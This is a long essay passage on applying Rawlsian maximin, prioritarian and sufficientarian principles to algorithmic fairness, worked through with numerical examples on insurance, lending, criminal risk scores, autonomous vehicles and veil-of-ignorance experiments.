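*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi) proposes measuring maximin by the average benefit of the worst-off 5 percent, so that one unusual case does not decide the result. It treats group fairness as a separate question. A theory of justice describes how benefits should ideally be divided among individuals. Real systems always fall short of that ideal, and measures of group fairness test whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others.

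The paper's main example has six people who earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In one version, members of groups A and B alternate up the wage scale. In the other, B's three members earn the three lowest wages. Maximin and leximin rank the versions equally, because both have the same six wages. But if the groups are equally talented and motivated, and the pattern is not a coincidence, the second version suggests that B's members had worse opportunities.

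Two tests could detect such a pattern. One is whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5 percent overall. The other is whether the worst-off 5 percent of each group receive the same benefit on average. Both tests could be unreliable for small groups, since 5 percent of a group of 40 is only two people.

The tests can also conflict with maximin. Suppose the worst-off members of the two groups average 10 and 10 under one design, and 12 and 15 under another. The first design passes the second test, but both averages are higher under the second design. Requiring equality would again mean levelling down. The paper therefore considers requiring a minimum level for each group, though people may disagree about whether a remaining gap is unjust.

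Separating the two questions shows what is wrong with simply replacing "individual" with "group" in a theory of justice. Suppose people need 10 units of food to survive. In one group of 100, 95 people have 10.2 units and 5 have 2. In another, 95 have 9.8 units and 5 have 20. The first group averages 9.79 units and the second 10.31, so only the first would violate a rule that every group must average at least 10, even though 5 people would starve in the first group and 95 in the second.

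### An insurance scheme that maximin would abolish

Looking only at individuals can lead to strange results too. For example, a mutual insurance company, which its customers own, might have 1,000 customers, 50 of whom each lose 1,000 in a year. The program that assesses claims refuses one valid claim and pays one customer who had no loss. The company therefore makes 50 payments of 1,000 and charges every customer a premium of 50 to cover them.

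| Customers | Number | Result with insurance | Result without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss and no payment | 949 | −50 | 0 |
| Loss, claim paid | 49 | −50 | −1,000 |
| Loss, claim wrongly refused | 1 | −1,050 | −1,000 |
| No loss, claim wrongly paid | 1 | +950 | 0 |

The customer whose claim is refused ends up 1,050 worse off, including the premium. Without insurance, nobody would lose more than 1,000. Maximin over individuals and leximin would therefore both require abolishing the scheme, even though this would leave 49 other people each 950 worse off. A lower premium or a more accurate program would not change this result unless the program never refused a valid claim.

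One reply is to follow Rawls in setting aside extreme cases. The least advantaged would then be one of the larger groups of customers, all of whom end the year at −50. They bought insurance because they prefer that loss to a 5 percent chance of losing 1,000. But this reply leaves out the person the program harmed, so it is poorly suited to judging the program by its errors.

Listing each customer's risk at the start of the year seems better. Insurance reduces the chance of losing 1,000 or more from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, for a guaranteed cost of 50. If the program wrongly refuses some customers' claims more often than others', the list shows their higher risks. Customers who lose out can still demand a way to appeal, and the company can provide one without closing.

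People behind Rawls's veil of ignorance do not know how likely they are to occupy each position, so they could not distinguish a program that wrongly refuses one customer from one that wrongly refuses forty. Designers who use the veil to choose between programs have to allow the people behind it some knowledge of probabilities.

### People missing from the list

The insurance table includes only customers, but automated decisions also affect people the programs do not score. If a court uses a program to predict reoffending, the program's mistakes affect future victims of crime and the taxpayers who fund prisons, as well as defendants. A hiring program affects the new employee's colleagues, and a program that recommends books affects authors. The problem of whom to count did not arise in the same form for Rawls, because his principles cover everyone in a society.

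Which groups designers count can determine which program maximin selects. Suppose a strict program places a burden of up to 6 on defendants and up to 3 on victims, while a lenient one places up to 2 on defendants and up to 8 on victims. Maximin selects the lenient program if only defendants count, but the strict one if victims count too. Defenders of counting only defendants could reply that the court imposes the burden on defendants, while offenders impose the burden on victims. This is a serious argument about responsibility, and resolving it requires more than maximin.

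People can also be missing because they do not use a product yet. Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *Rawlsian AI fairness loopholes*, criticise the view that a technology is fair if it performs as well as possible for the least advantaged. They exaggerate when they say that AI researchers and developers have "uniformly" adopted this view, because many methods require equal rates instead, but the loopholes they describe are real.

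In "subgroup test ballooning", a company first adapts a product to people who are quick to take up new technology, because they provide feedback sooner. The company could argue that everyone will benefit eventually, including the least advantaged. The difference principle sets a higher standard, requiring the arrangement that would benefit the least advantaged most. If a product shaped around early users is harder to adapt for others later, the promise of eventual benefits is a weak defence.

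The other is "snapshot-representative evaluation", in which developers test a product on a sample of its current users. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5 percent of words wrong for one group of users, 10 percent for a second and 40 percent for a third. If everyone in the third group stops using it, the highest error rate for any group of users falls from 40 to 10 percent, and the company can report better results for its worst-off users although the product has not improved for anybody. To avoid this, developers would need to test the product on people who might want to use it, including those who have stopped.

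### What the numbers stand for

Even with a complete list, we can measure the wrong thing. Measures taken from the model itself, such as its error rate for a group or a person's distance from a representative, are the easiest to collect. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, compares these measures to money. Both are easy to count and rank, but they matter to people mainly for what they make possible.

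One of Lundgard's examples is an online hiring platform that sends applicants a timed test. To help disabled people, the platform might send tests to more of them. But many tests do not work with screen readers, which blind people use to turn text into speech or braille. Sending more blind applicants such tests would increase their opportunities according to the platform's data, but would give them no real chance of getting the job.

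Lundgard also questions whether greater accuracy was a benefit in the autocomplete experiment by Hashimoto and colleagues. Speakers of African-American English might welcome better predictions, because phones often mark their words as mistakes, or they might find it insulting for a phone to imitate a dialect they use partly to express solidarity with each other. The researchers did not record the backgrounds of the online workers who rated their satisfaction, so the ratings do not establish what speakers of the dialect want.

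A second option is to measure the good that a system allocates, such as loans. Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, thinks that welfare is what ultimately matters, but accepts the allocated good as a substitute because no single measure of welfare suits every decision. His discussion of a mortgage model illustrates how much can depend on the substitute. A version of the model designed to be fairer had these effects on Black applicants:

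| | Original model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Average loan | $258,280 | $163,820 |
| Total lending | about $1.2 billion | about $2.0 billion |

The fairer model looks better by number of approvals and total lending, but worse by average loan size. The overall false positive rate also rose to 4.6 times its previous level. Buijsman treats false positives as loans that people cannot afford, and thinks it plausible that the change left Black applicants worse off in the long run. That conclusion is uncertain because, if the model learned from lenders' past decisions, a false positive may be someone who could have repaid but was turned down by a lender, perhaps unfairly.

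Buijsman recommends focusing on the kind of error that most damages people's welfare. For loans, he thinks this is the false positive, because defaulting is so costly. For a program that diagnoses cancer, it is probably the false negative, provided doctors confirm a positive result before starting treatment. *Measuring the right thing* uses his account to choose a measure for a bank, and points out that others can then trace the choice to a stated idea of fairness. They can also challenge it, for example by asking whether a refused loan does more damage than Buijsman assumes.

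### Primary goods and capabilities

Rawls measured people's positions by their share of primary goods, which include rights, liberties, opportunities, positions of authority, income and wealth. This measure is much broader than accuracy or the number of loans. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1979 that it is still too narrow, because people differ in what they can do with the same goods.

Suppose two people each earn $30,000 a year, but one uses a wheelchair and spends $8,000 on taxis because the local buses have no ramps. Their incomes are equal, but Sen would compare their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do and be things they value, such as getting to work or seeing friends. An extra $8,000 would pay for the taxis, but it would not make offices accessible or stop employers from avoiding disabled applicants.

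Rawls agreed that using the same index of primary goods for people with serious disabilities would be unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought other principles should determine their care and support. This reply works less well for a designer who borrows only the difference principle, because disabled people also apply for jobs and loans, and a system that uses maximin alone has no other principle to protect them.

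Capabilities, however, are harder to rank. Suppose one applicant can travel to an interview but cannot complete the online test, while another can complete the test but cannot travel. Maximin requires a decision about which of them is worse off. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who defends capabilities, has said that using several different measures would make it unclear who is least well off, and so put the case for the difference principle in doubt. Defenders of primary goods add that a measure of justice must be public so that anyone can check it. Measuring capabilities may also require a lot of personal information, which raises the same problem of intrusive questions that luck egalitarians face.

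Lundgard proposes that the people a system affects should help choose its measures democratically. That would make the choice more legitimate, although participants might still disagree about how to weigh one capability against another. The conflict may be less severe for a system with a narrow purpose than for a whole society. The hiring platform could report the share of blind applicants who can finish its test, which is a single number that measures capability and that outsiders can check.

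### Worst off in the data and worst off in life

A person who does badly in one system may still be well off overall. In the hiring example, the applicant with ten years of experience has the largest burden, but may be a well-paid specialist looking for a change. An applicant whose file matches the representative exactly has a burden of zero, but may have been out of work for a year. Applying maximin to the distances would help the specialist first.

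Buijsman considers the same problem in healthcare, where the worst off could be the people in the worst health or the poorest people in society. A rich patient with an aggressive cancer belongs to the first group, and a poor patient with a mild illness to the second. He concludes that the difference principle is ultimately about the second group, because it covers society as a whole. He still doesn't think hospitals should treat the poor patient first. Treating the sickest first probably helps the poor as well as everyone else, and he would judge the policy by whether it does.

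His view is closer to Rawls's than most algorithms are, but it is easier to apply to a health service than to a single program. A hospital's diagnostic program may have no record of patients' incomes, and an employer rarely knows which applicants are poor. Researchers usually compare groups by race or sex, partly because the field grew out of concerns about discrimination. Buijsman recommends that they also examine the effects on people of low socio-economic status, who can be worse off even when a system treats both sexes and all ethnic groups equally well.

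## How much others may be made to pay

Knowing who is worst off does not settle how much other people should give up to help them. Suppose the designers of a system that affects 1,000 people can either place a burden of 10 on one person and none on the other 999, or place a burden of 9 on all 1,000. Maximin and leximin both favor the second option because its largest burden is smaller. Choosing it reduces one person's burden from 10 to 9 but raises the total burden from 10 to 9,000.

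One person does gain, so this is not levelling down. The problem is how much others lose, which is much more than in the earlier examples. RFKM increased the average distance by about 5 percent, and in the example with groups of 900 and 100 people, minimax added 36 errors in one group to remove 15 in the other. Maximin sets no limit on such losses, as long as nobody else ends up with a larger burden than the worst-off person had.

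### Harsanyi's objection

Suppose someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Maximin judges each choice by its worst possible result, which for Chicago is dying in a plane crash. It therefore requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the other job would be. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argues that nobody could live by this rule, since it would also forbid crossing a street.

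Harsanyi thinks the difference principle has the same fault. In one example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, but that depends on how we measure their positions. If we compare how long each will live, the worst outcome is the same either way, because whoever goes without the drug dies at once. Leximin then breaks the tie by comparing how long the treated patient would live, which favours the otherwise healthy patient.

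In another of his examples, which is harder to answer, a very expensive treatment would slightly improve the condition of one person with a severe intellectual disability, but paying for it would deprive many gifted students of higher education. Maximin requires the treatment however many students lose out. Rawls defended such priority with Kant's idea that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replies that educating the students does not use the disabled person as a means, because that person had no prior right to the resources. If it did, sacrificing the students' important interests for that person's minor one would be worse.

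Harsanyi's alternative also uses a veil of ignorance, but gives each chooser an equal chance of being anyone in society. A rational chooser then picks the option with the highest average utility. In the 1,000-person example, the expected burden is 0.01 under the first option and 9 under the second. A chooser who minimised expected burdens would prefer the second only if they believed their chance of being the unlucky person was above 90 percent, when it is actually 0.1 percent.

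Minimising the average burden can also impose too much, in this case on the worst-off person. Suppose the only way to spare one person a burden of 10 is to impose a burden of 0.011 on each of the 1,000. The total would rise from 10 to 11, so minimising the average means leaving the whole burden on one person. If the large burden is a wrongful arrest and the small one is a slightly longer wait at a border, many people would prefer the longer wait.

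Harsanyi could reply that 10 is then too low a number for a wrongful arrest. In his theory, utility measures how much something matters to a person, as shown by the risks they are willing to take. This is a good reply if a burden list measures burdens that way, but not if the list contains distances or error rates, which don't measure how much each mistake matters to the person who suffers it.

### Rawls's answers

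In 1974, Rawls answered the medical and educational examples by saying that maximin is not meant for small-scale situations. Harsanyi objected that a country also has to decide whether to give medical resources to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and asked how many people it takes before different moral principles apply.

Rawls does not need to give a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he had no universal principle and thought the right principle for a thing depends on what kind of thing it is. A society's institutions differ in kind as well as size from a doctor's choice between two patients. A national health service is a harder case, because it is an institution. But the difference principle mainly compares the income and wealth of social groups, and Rawls left the care of people with serious disabilities to other principles.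 These replies defend his theory better than they defend an algorithm that applies maximin to individuals within one system.

The New York job example is also less damaging to Rawls than it first appears. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguishes maximin as a standard of fair distribution from maximin as a rule for uncertain choices. He calls them "two very different things" and says that his reasons for the first do not depend on the second. A person may reasonably risk a flight for their own benefit, but it does not follow that a society may impose a loss on one person for the benefit of others.

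In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls considers the objection that a tiny loss to the poorest could rule out an enormous gain for everyone else. He replies that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities, because in a just society the prospects of different groups tend to move together. A legislature can also adjust taxes by small amounts. The designers of an algorithm, however, may have only a few models to choose from, and they may face the kind of trade-off Rawls sets aside.

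Otsuka's comparison of complaints suggests a limit that does not require adding up burdens across people. Under the first option, the unlucky person can complain of bearing 10 instead of 9 and of being far worse off than everyone else. Under the second, each of the other 999 people can complain of bearing 9 instead of 0. Even one of these complaints seems stronger than the unlucky person's, because it concerns a loss of 9 rather than 1 and the person making it would end up with almost as large a burden. Someone who wants to justify a policy to each person could therefore reject maximin here without being a utilitarian.

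### Between the average and the worst case

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike maximin, it allows a large enough gain to other people to outweigh a loss to the worst off. One way to apply it to burdens is to raise each burden to a power p and add up the results:

Σ bᵢᵖ, with p greater than 1.

When p is 1, this is the total burden. As p grows, large burdens count for more, and in the limit the ranking becomes leximin. In the 1,000-person example, the first option scores 10ᵖ and the second scores 1,000 × 9ᵖ. The second is better only if (10/9)ᵖ exceeds 1,000, which requires p above about 65.6. With p = 2, the scores are 100 and 81,000.

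The rule would place a burden on all 1,000 people to spare one of them a burden of 10, as long as each person's burden was below 10 / 1,000^(1/p).

| p | Highest burden for each of the 1,000 | Their total burden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 316 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5.01 | 5,012 |
| 65.6 | 9.00 | 9,000 |

With p = 2, the rule allows the longer wait at the border to prevent the wrongful arrest, but does not allow a burden of 9 to be imposed on everyone. Most people would probably agree with both results. That does not establish that 2 is the right number, and a designer who prefers 3 is willing to make the group bear about three times as much.

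Sufficientarianism aims to bring everyone up to an adequate level instead of comparing everyone with the worst off. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes a version for groups, in which a system is fair once every group reaches a minimum level of utility. For burdens, the minimum becomes a ceiling. If the ceiling is 8, the first option puts one person over it and the second puts all 1,000 over it. If the ceiling is 9.5, the second option puts nobody over it. A small change in the ceiling can therefore reverse the choice, so designers need a reason for where they set it, for example that people with a higher burden could not pay their rent.

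### When extreme caution makes sense

Rawls gave three conditions under which maximin is a reasonable rule for an uncertain choice:

- The people choosing have no good estimates of the probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

Rawls later put most weight on the second and third conditions. He thought that choosing principles for a whole society met all three, since the choice is permanent and people could otherwise lose basic liberties.

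Few decisions about algorithms resemble this. An engineer who adjusts the cut-off in one product usually knows the error rates and can change the cut-off again next month. National laws and international agreements on AI come closest, because the technology is hard to predict and some possible outcomes are very bad. But the potential benefits of AI are also large, so there is probably much to gain above the minimum.

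High stakes can still justify caution when the probabilities are known. A wrong diagnosis or a wrongful conviction can ruin someone's life, so a designer has good reason to give these outcomes extra weight. This is less extreme than following maximin, which would mean ignoring how likely they are. People buy insurance out of caution, but someone following maximin would abolish the mutual insurance scheme described earlier because of one wrongly refused claim.

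A book recommender that avoids any risk of a bad suggestion will recommend more of what the reader already likes, which can defeat its purpose. Suppose a cautious system gives the reader 1 unit of enjoyment every time, while an adventurous one has an even chance of giving 3 or 0. Maximin selects the cautious system. Over 100 independent recommendations, the adventurous one totals 150 on average, and the chance that it totals less than the cautious system's 100 is below one in 2,000. The reader can also abandon a bad book. A motion sensor that switches on the lights involves similarly low stakes and frequent repetition, so maximising the average seems sensible there too.

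Repetition helps only if the same person receives both the good and the bad results. A speech recogniser may make millions of trivial mistakes, but if most of them affect people with one accent, those people never get the compensating gains.

People who bet on horses take the opposite attitude to risk. Following maximin would mean never placing a bet, which is useless advice to someone who enjoys betting. A better design might set a strict limit on what the person can lose and allow risky bets within it. Designers of other systems could similarly rule out intolerable burdens and accept ordinary risks below that level.

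### Whether the parties would choose it

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that the people behind Rawls's veil would reject the difference principle even if Rawls is right to withhold probabilities from them. Suppose one policy gives Ann and Ben a benefit of 4 each. Another tosses a coin and gives one of them 10 and the other 3.9. Whoever you are, the second policy gives you an even chance of gaining 6 and an even chance of losing 0.1 compared with the first. You can work this out without knowing the probability that you are Ann. But if the difference principle applies to the final results, it selects the first policy, because under the second someone will end up with 3.9.

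In *Principles of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019) argue in reply to Gustafsson that his models beg the question in favour of utilitarianism by assuming that what is rational for one person is also rational for a group. They also say that the models conflict with the fairness constraints of Rawls's original position, which puts impartiality ahead of rational self-interest.

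In the coin-toss example, these replies shift attention from what each person would accept in advance to what others can say to the loser afterwards. This matters, but the loser had an equal chance of winning and lost only 0.1. It would be more persuasive if the loser ended up with nothing. The replies also weaken Rawls's argument, because the more the fairness constraints determine the result, the less support the difference principle gets from the claim that self-interested people would choose it.

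Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks people often mistake the dispute for a purely technical one about decision theory. He argues that Rawls's version of the veil of ignorance represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's version, which gives each person an equal chance of being anyone, represents an ideal of impersonality. If so, a designer cannot choose between the two veils by finding a better theory of rational choice.

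### Building the price into a model

Computer scientists have written several of these compromises into training methods. Heidari and colleagues let a model minimise its prediction errors only if it also keeps a measure of welfare above a floor:

(1/n) Σ bᵢ^α ≥ τ.

Here bᵢ is a person's benefit, τ is the floor, and α is between 0 and 1. Lower values of α give more weight to people with small benefits. These weights are far from maximin. An extended version of the measure allows negative values of α, but even then the ranking agrees with maximin in their earlier five-person example only if α is below about −63.6.

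They tested the method on the records of 5,278 defendants from the COMPAS dispute. They assigned a benefit of 0 to defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend, 1 to those predicted correctly, and 1.5 to those wrongly predicted not to reoffend. As the floor rose, accuracy, inequality and the differences in error rates between black and white defendants all fell. Being male initially counted against a defendant, but at higher floors it counted in his favour.

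These results look better than they are, because a model can meet a high floor by predicting that more people will not reoffend. If it predicts this for everyone, the differences between the groups disappear. The benefit scores also leave out any harm that released defendants might do to others. In the second test, on crime data from 1,994 US communities, the model met high floors mainly by adding the same amount to every prediction. This raises everyone's recorded benefit but does not change the difference between two groups' average predictions.

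Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, works with losses instead of benefits and minimises

(1/λ) log((1/n) Σ e^(λℓᵢ)),

where ℓᵢ is person i's loss. When λ is close to 0, this is approximately the average loss. As λ grows, it approaches the largest loss. In the 1,000-person example, the second option becomes preferable once λ exceeds about 6.9.

The threshold for λ depends on the units. If designers recorded the same burdens as 100 and 90, it would fall to 0.69, while the threshold for p would stay at 65.6 because powers compare burdens by their ratio. If everyone already bore an extra burden of 10 on the original scale from another system, the threshold for λ would not change, but the threshold for p would rise to about 135. Before copying a weight from one system to another, designers therefore have to check what the scale measures and which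 burdens it leaves out.

Rigobon trained models on five public datasets to measure how much the average loss has to rise to reduce the largest loss. With a simple model, the trade-off was clear in the COMPAS and community crime data. On the bank marketing, income and credit card data, changing λ did little to help the worst-off person. So the conflict between maximin and minimizing the average loss may be large in one system and hardly matter in another, either because helping the worst off barely raises the average loss or because no available model can help them.

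A more flexible model sometimes reduced the conflict. On the COMPAS data, neural networks with more layers could greatly reduce the largest individual loss without raising the average. Before imposing larger losses on other people, designers should check whether a better model would make those losses unnecessary. However, Rigobon measured the models' losses on the same people whose records trained them, and suspects that giving strong priority to the worst off makes a model depend more on the particular sample. The gain may therefore be smaller for new defendants.

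Protecting the worst-off individual can also make the worst-off group worse off. As λ increased on the COMPAS data, racial groups' average losses became more equal, but the average across groups and the highest group loss both rose.

Designers who do not want to choose a weight in advance can first work out which trades are possible. Wilms and Heitz study the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules for which neither fairness nor the decision maker's utility can be increased without reducing the other. They prove that, for a wide range of standards for comparing groups, every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off to each person's probability of success, and that the cut-off may differ between groups. Some of these rules select people below the cut-off instead of above it.

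One simulation has payoffs that could describe a treatment with severe side effects. Patients with the disease gain 1 from treatment, and patients without it lose 1. The decision maker gains 1 from treating a patient with the disease and loses 0.5 from treating one without it. The decision maker therefore wants to treat everyone whose probability of disease is above one third, although treatment benefits patients on average only if that probability is above one half.

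Wilms and Heitz measured unfairness as the gap between two groups' average benefits. When the gap had to be below about 0.18, the most profitable rules allowed treatment for patients in one group only if their probability of disease was low enough. Those rules excluded the patients who would have gained most from treatment, which narrowed the gap by making the better-off group worse off.

Maximin would not require this. It would raise the cut-off for the worse-off group from one third towards one half, sparing its members treatments that are likely to harm them. As the cut-off rises, the decision maker loses more for each unit of benefit to patients. If a patient with a 40 percent chance of having the disease is not treated, the decision maker loses 0.1 and the patient gains 0.2 on average, a loss of 0.5 per unit of benefit. The loss per unit is 1.75 at 45 percent and 11.75 at 49 percent.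 Maximin accepts all of these losses as long as that group remains worst off. A prioritarian would stop raising the cut-off at some point, and the frontier shows how much the decision maker would lose with each further step.

### Collisions between vehicles and people

Derek Leben, whose 2025 book favours a minimum level of accuracy, earlier proposed maximin itself for self-driving cars. In *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), he considers collisions in which every available manoeuvre endangers someone. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre with the highest minimum chance. If manoeuvres tie, it compares the next-lowest chances. Leben argues that self-interested people would agree to this rule if they did not know which of the endangered people they would be.

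Maximin can usually distinguish between manoeuvres because chances of survival come in degrees, but following it can lead to many more deaths. Suppose a car endangers ten people. If it swerves, one has a 10 percent chance of survival and the other nine have a 99 percent chance. If it goes straight, all ten have an 11 percent chance. Under maximin, the car goes straight, which raises the expected number of deaths from about 1 to about 9 to improve one person's chance of survival by one percentage point.

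The philosopher Geoff Keeling objects that the algorithm gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person. Rawls's three conditions support this objection, because only one of them is met. The outcomes are grave, but the car has estimates of the probabilities, and the other nine people have much to gain above an 11 percent chance of survival. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten would have a 90 percent chance of surviving if the car swerved.

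Going straight exposes nine more people to almost the same danger, which is a problem for a defender of maximin who says that nobody should have to die for the benefit of others. A prioritarian rule would still favour the person with the worst prospects if the expected numbers of deaths were closer, for instance if swerving gave one person a 10 percent chance of surviving and nine people a 60 percent chance each, while going straight gave all ten a 54 percent chance. The expected number of deaths would then be 4.5 if the car swerved and 4.6 if it went straight, so going straight would give one person a much better chance while only slightly raising the expected number of deaths.

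### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi made opposite predictions about what rational people would choose, and researchers have since given real people versions of that choice. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In a harvesting game, members of a group had fields of different quality. An AI assistant could either increase the group's total harvest, mainly by helping people with better fields, or give priority to the worst off. Some participants knew their own position when they chose between these principles, and others did not.

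Participants who did not know their position were consistently more likely to choose to prioritise the worst off. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this. They cited fairness more often as a reason, and they were more likely to keep their choice after learning how it would affect them. This is some evidence against the view that people behind a veil favour the worst off only because they are afraid of losing.

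It is weaker evidence for maximin, because the participants had only two options, and someone who gives the worst off only moderate extra weight could choose the same one as someone who gives them absolute priority. In older experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups discussed a wider range of principles for distributing income before they knew what they would earn. They usually chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and hardly ever chose the difference principle. Their usual choice is close to restricted utility, the rival principle that Otsuka also expects people behind the veil to choose.

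Experiments like these can test what people will accept and whether they will stand by it after learning their position, but cannot by themselves determine what is just. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers use impartial points of view such as the veil mainly to assess and justify moral principles, not to explain people's judgements. Participants may be impartial and still misunderstand the risks, or share a prejudice about who deserves help. They also know that a bad result in a game will do them little harm, whereas someone wrongfully arrested may lose a job.

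Designers could learn more about how much others may be made to bear from an experiment that varied the burden on them. Researchers could ask participants how large a burden they would place on each of 1,000 people to spare one of them a burden of 10. A participant who would impose at most 1 is choosing as if p were 3, while a consistent supporter of maximin would impose 9.99.
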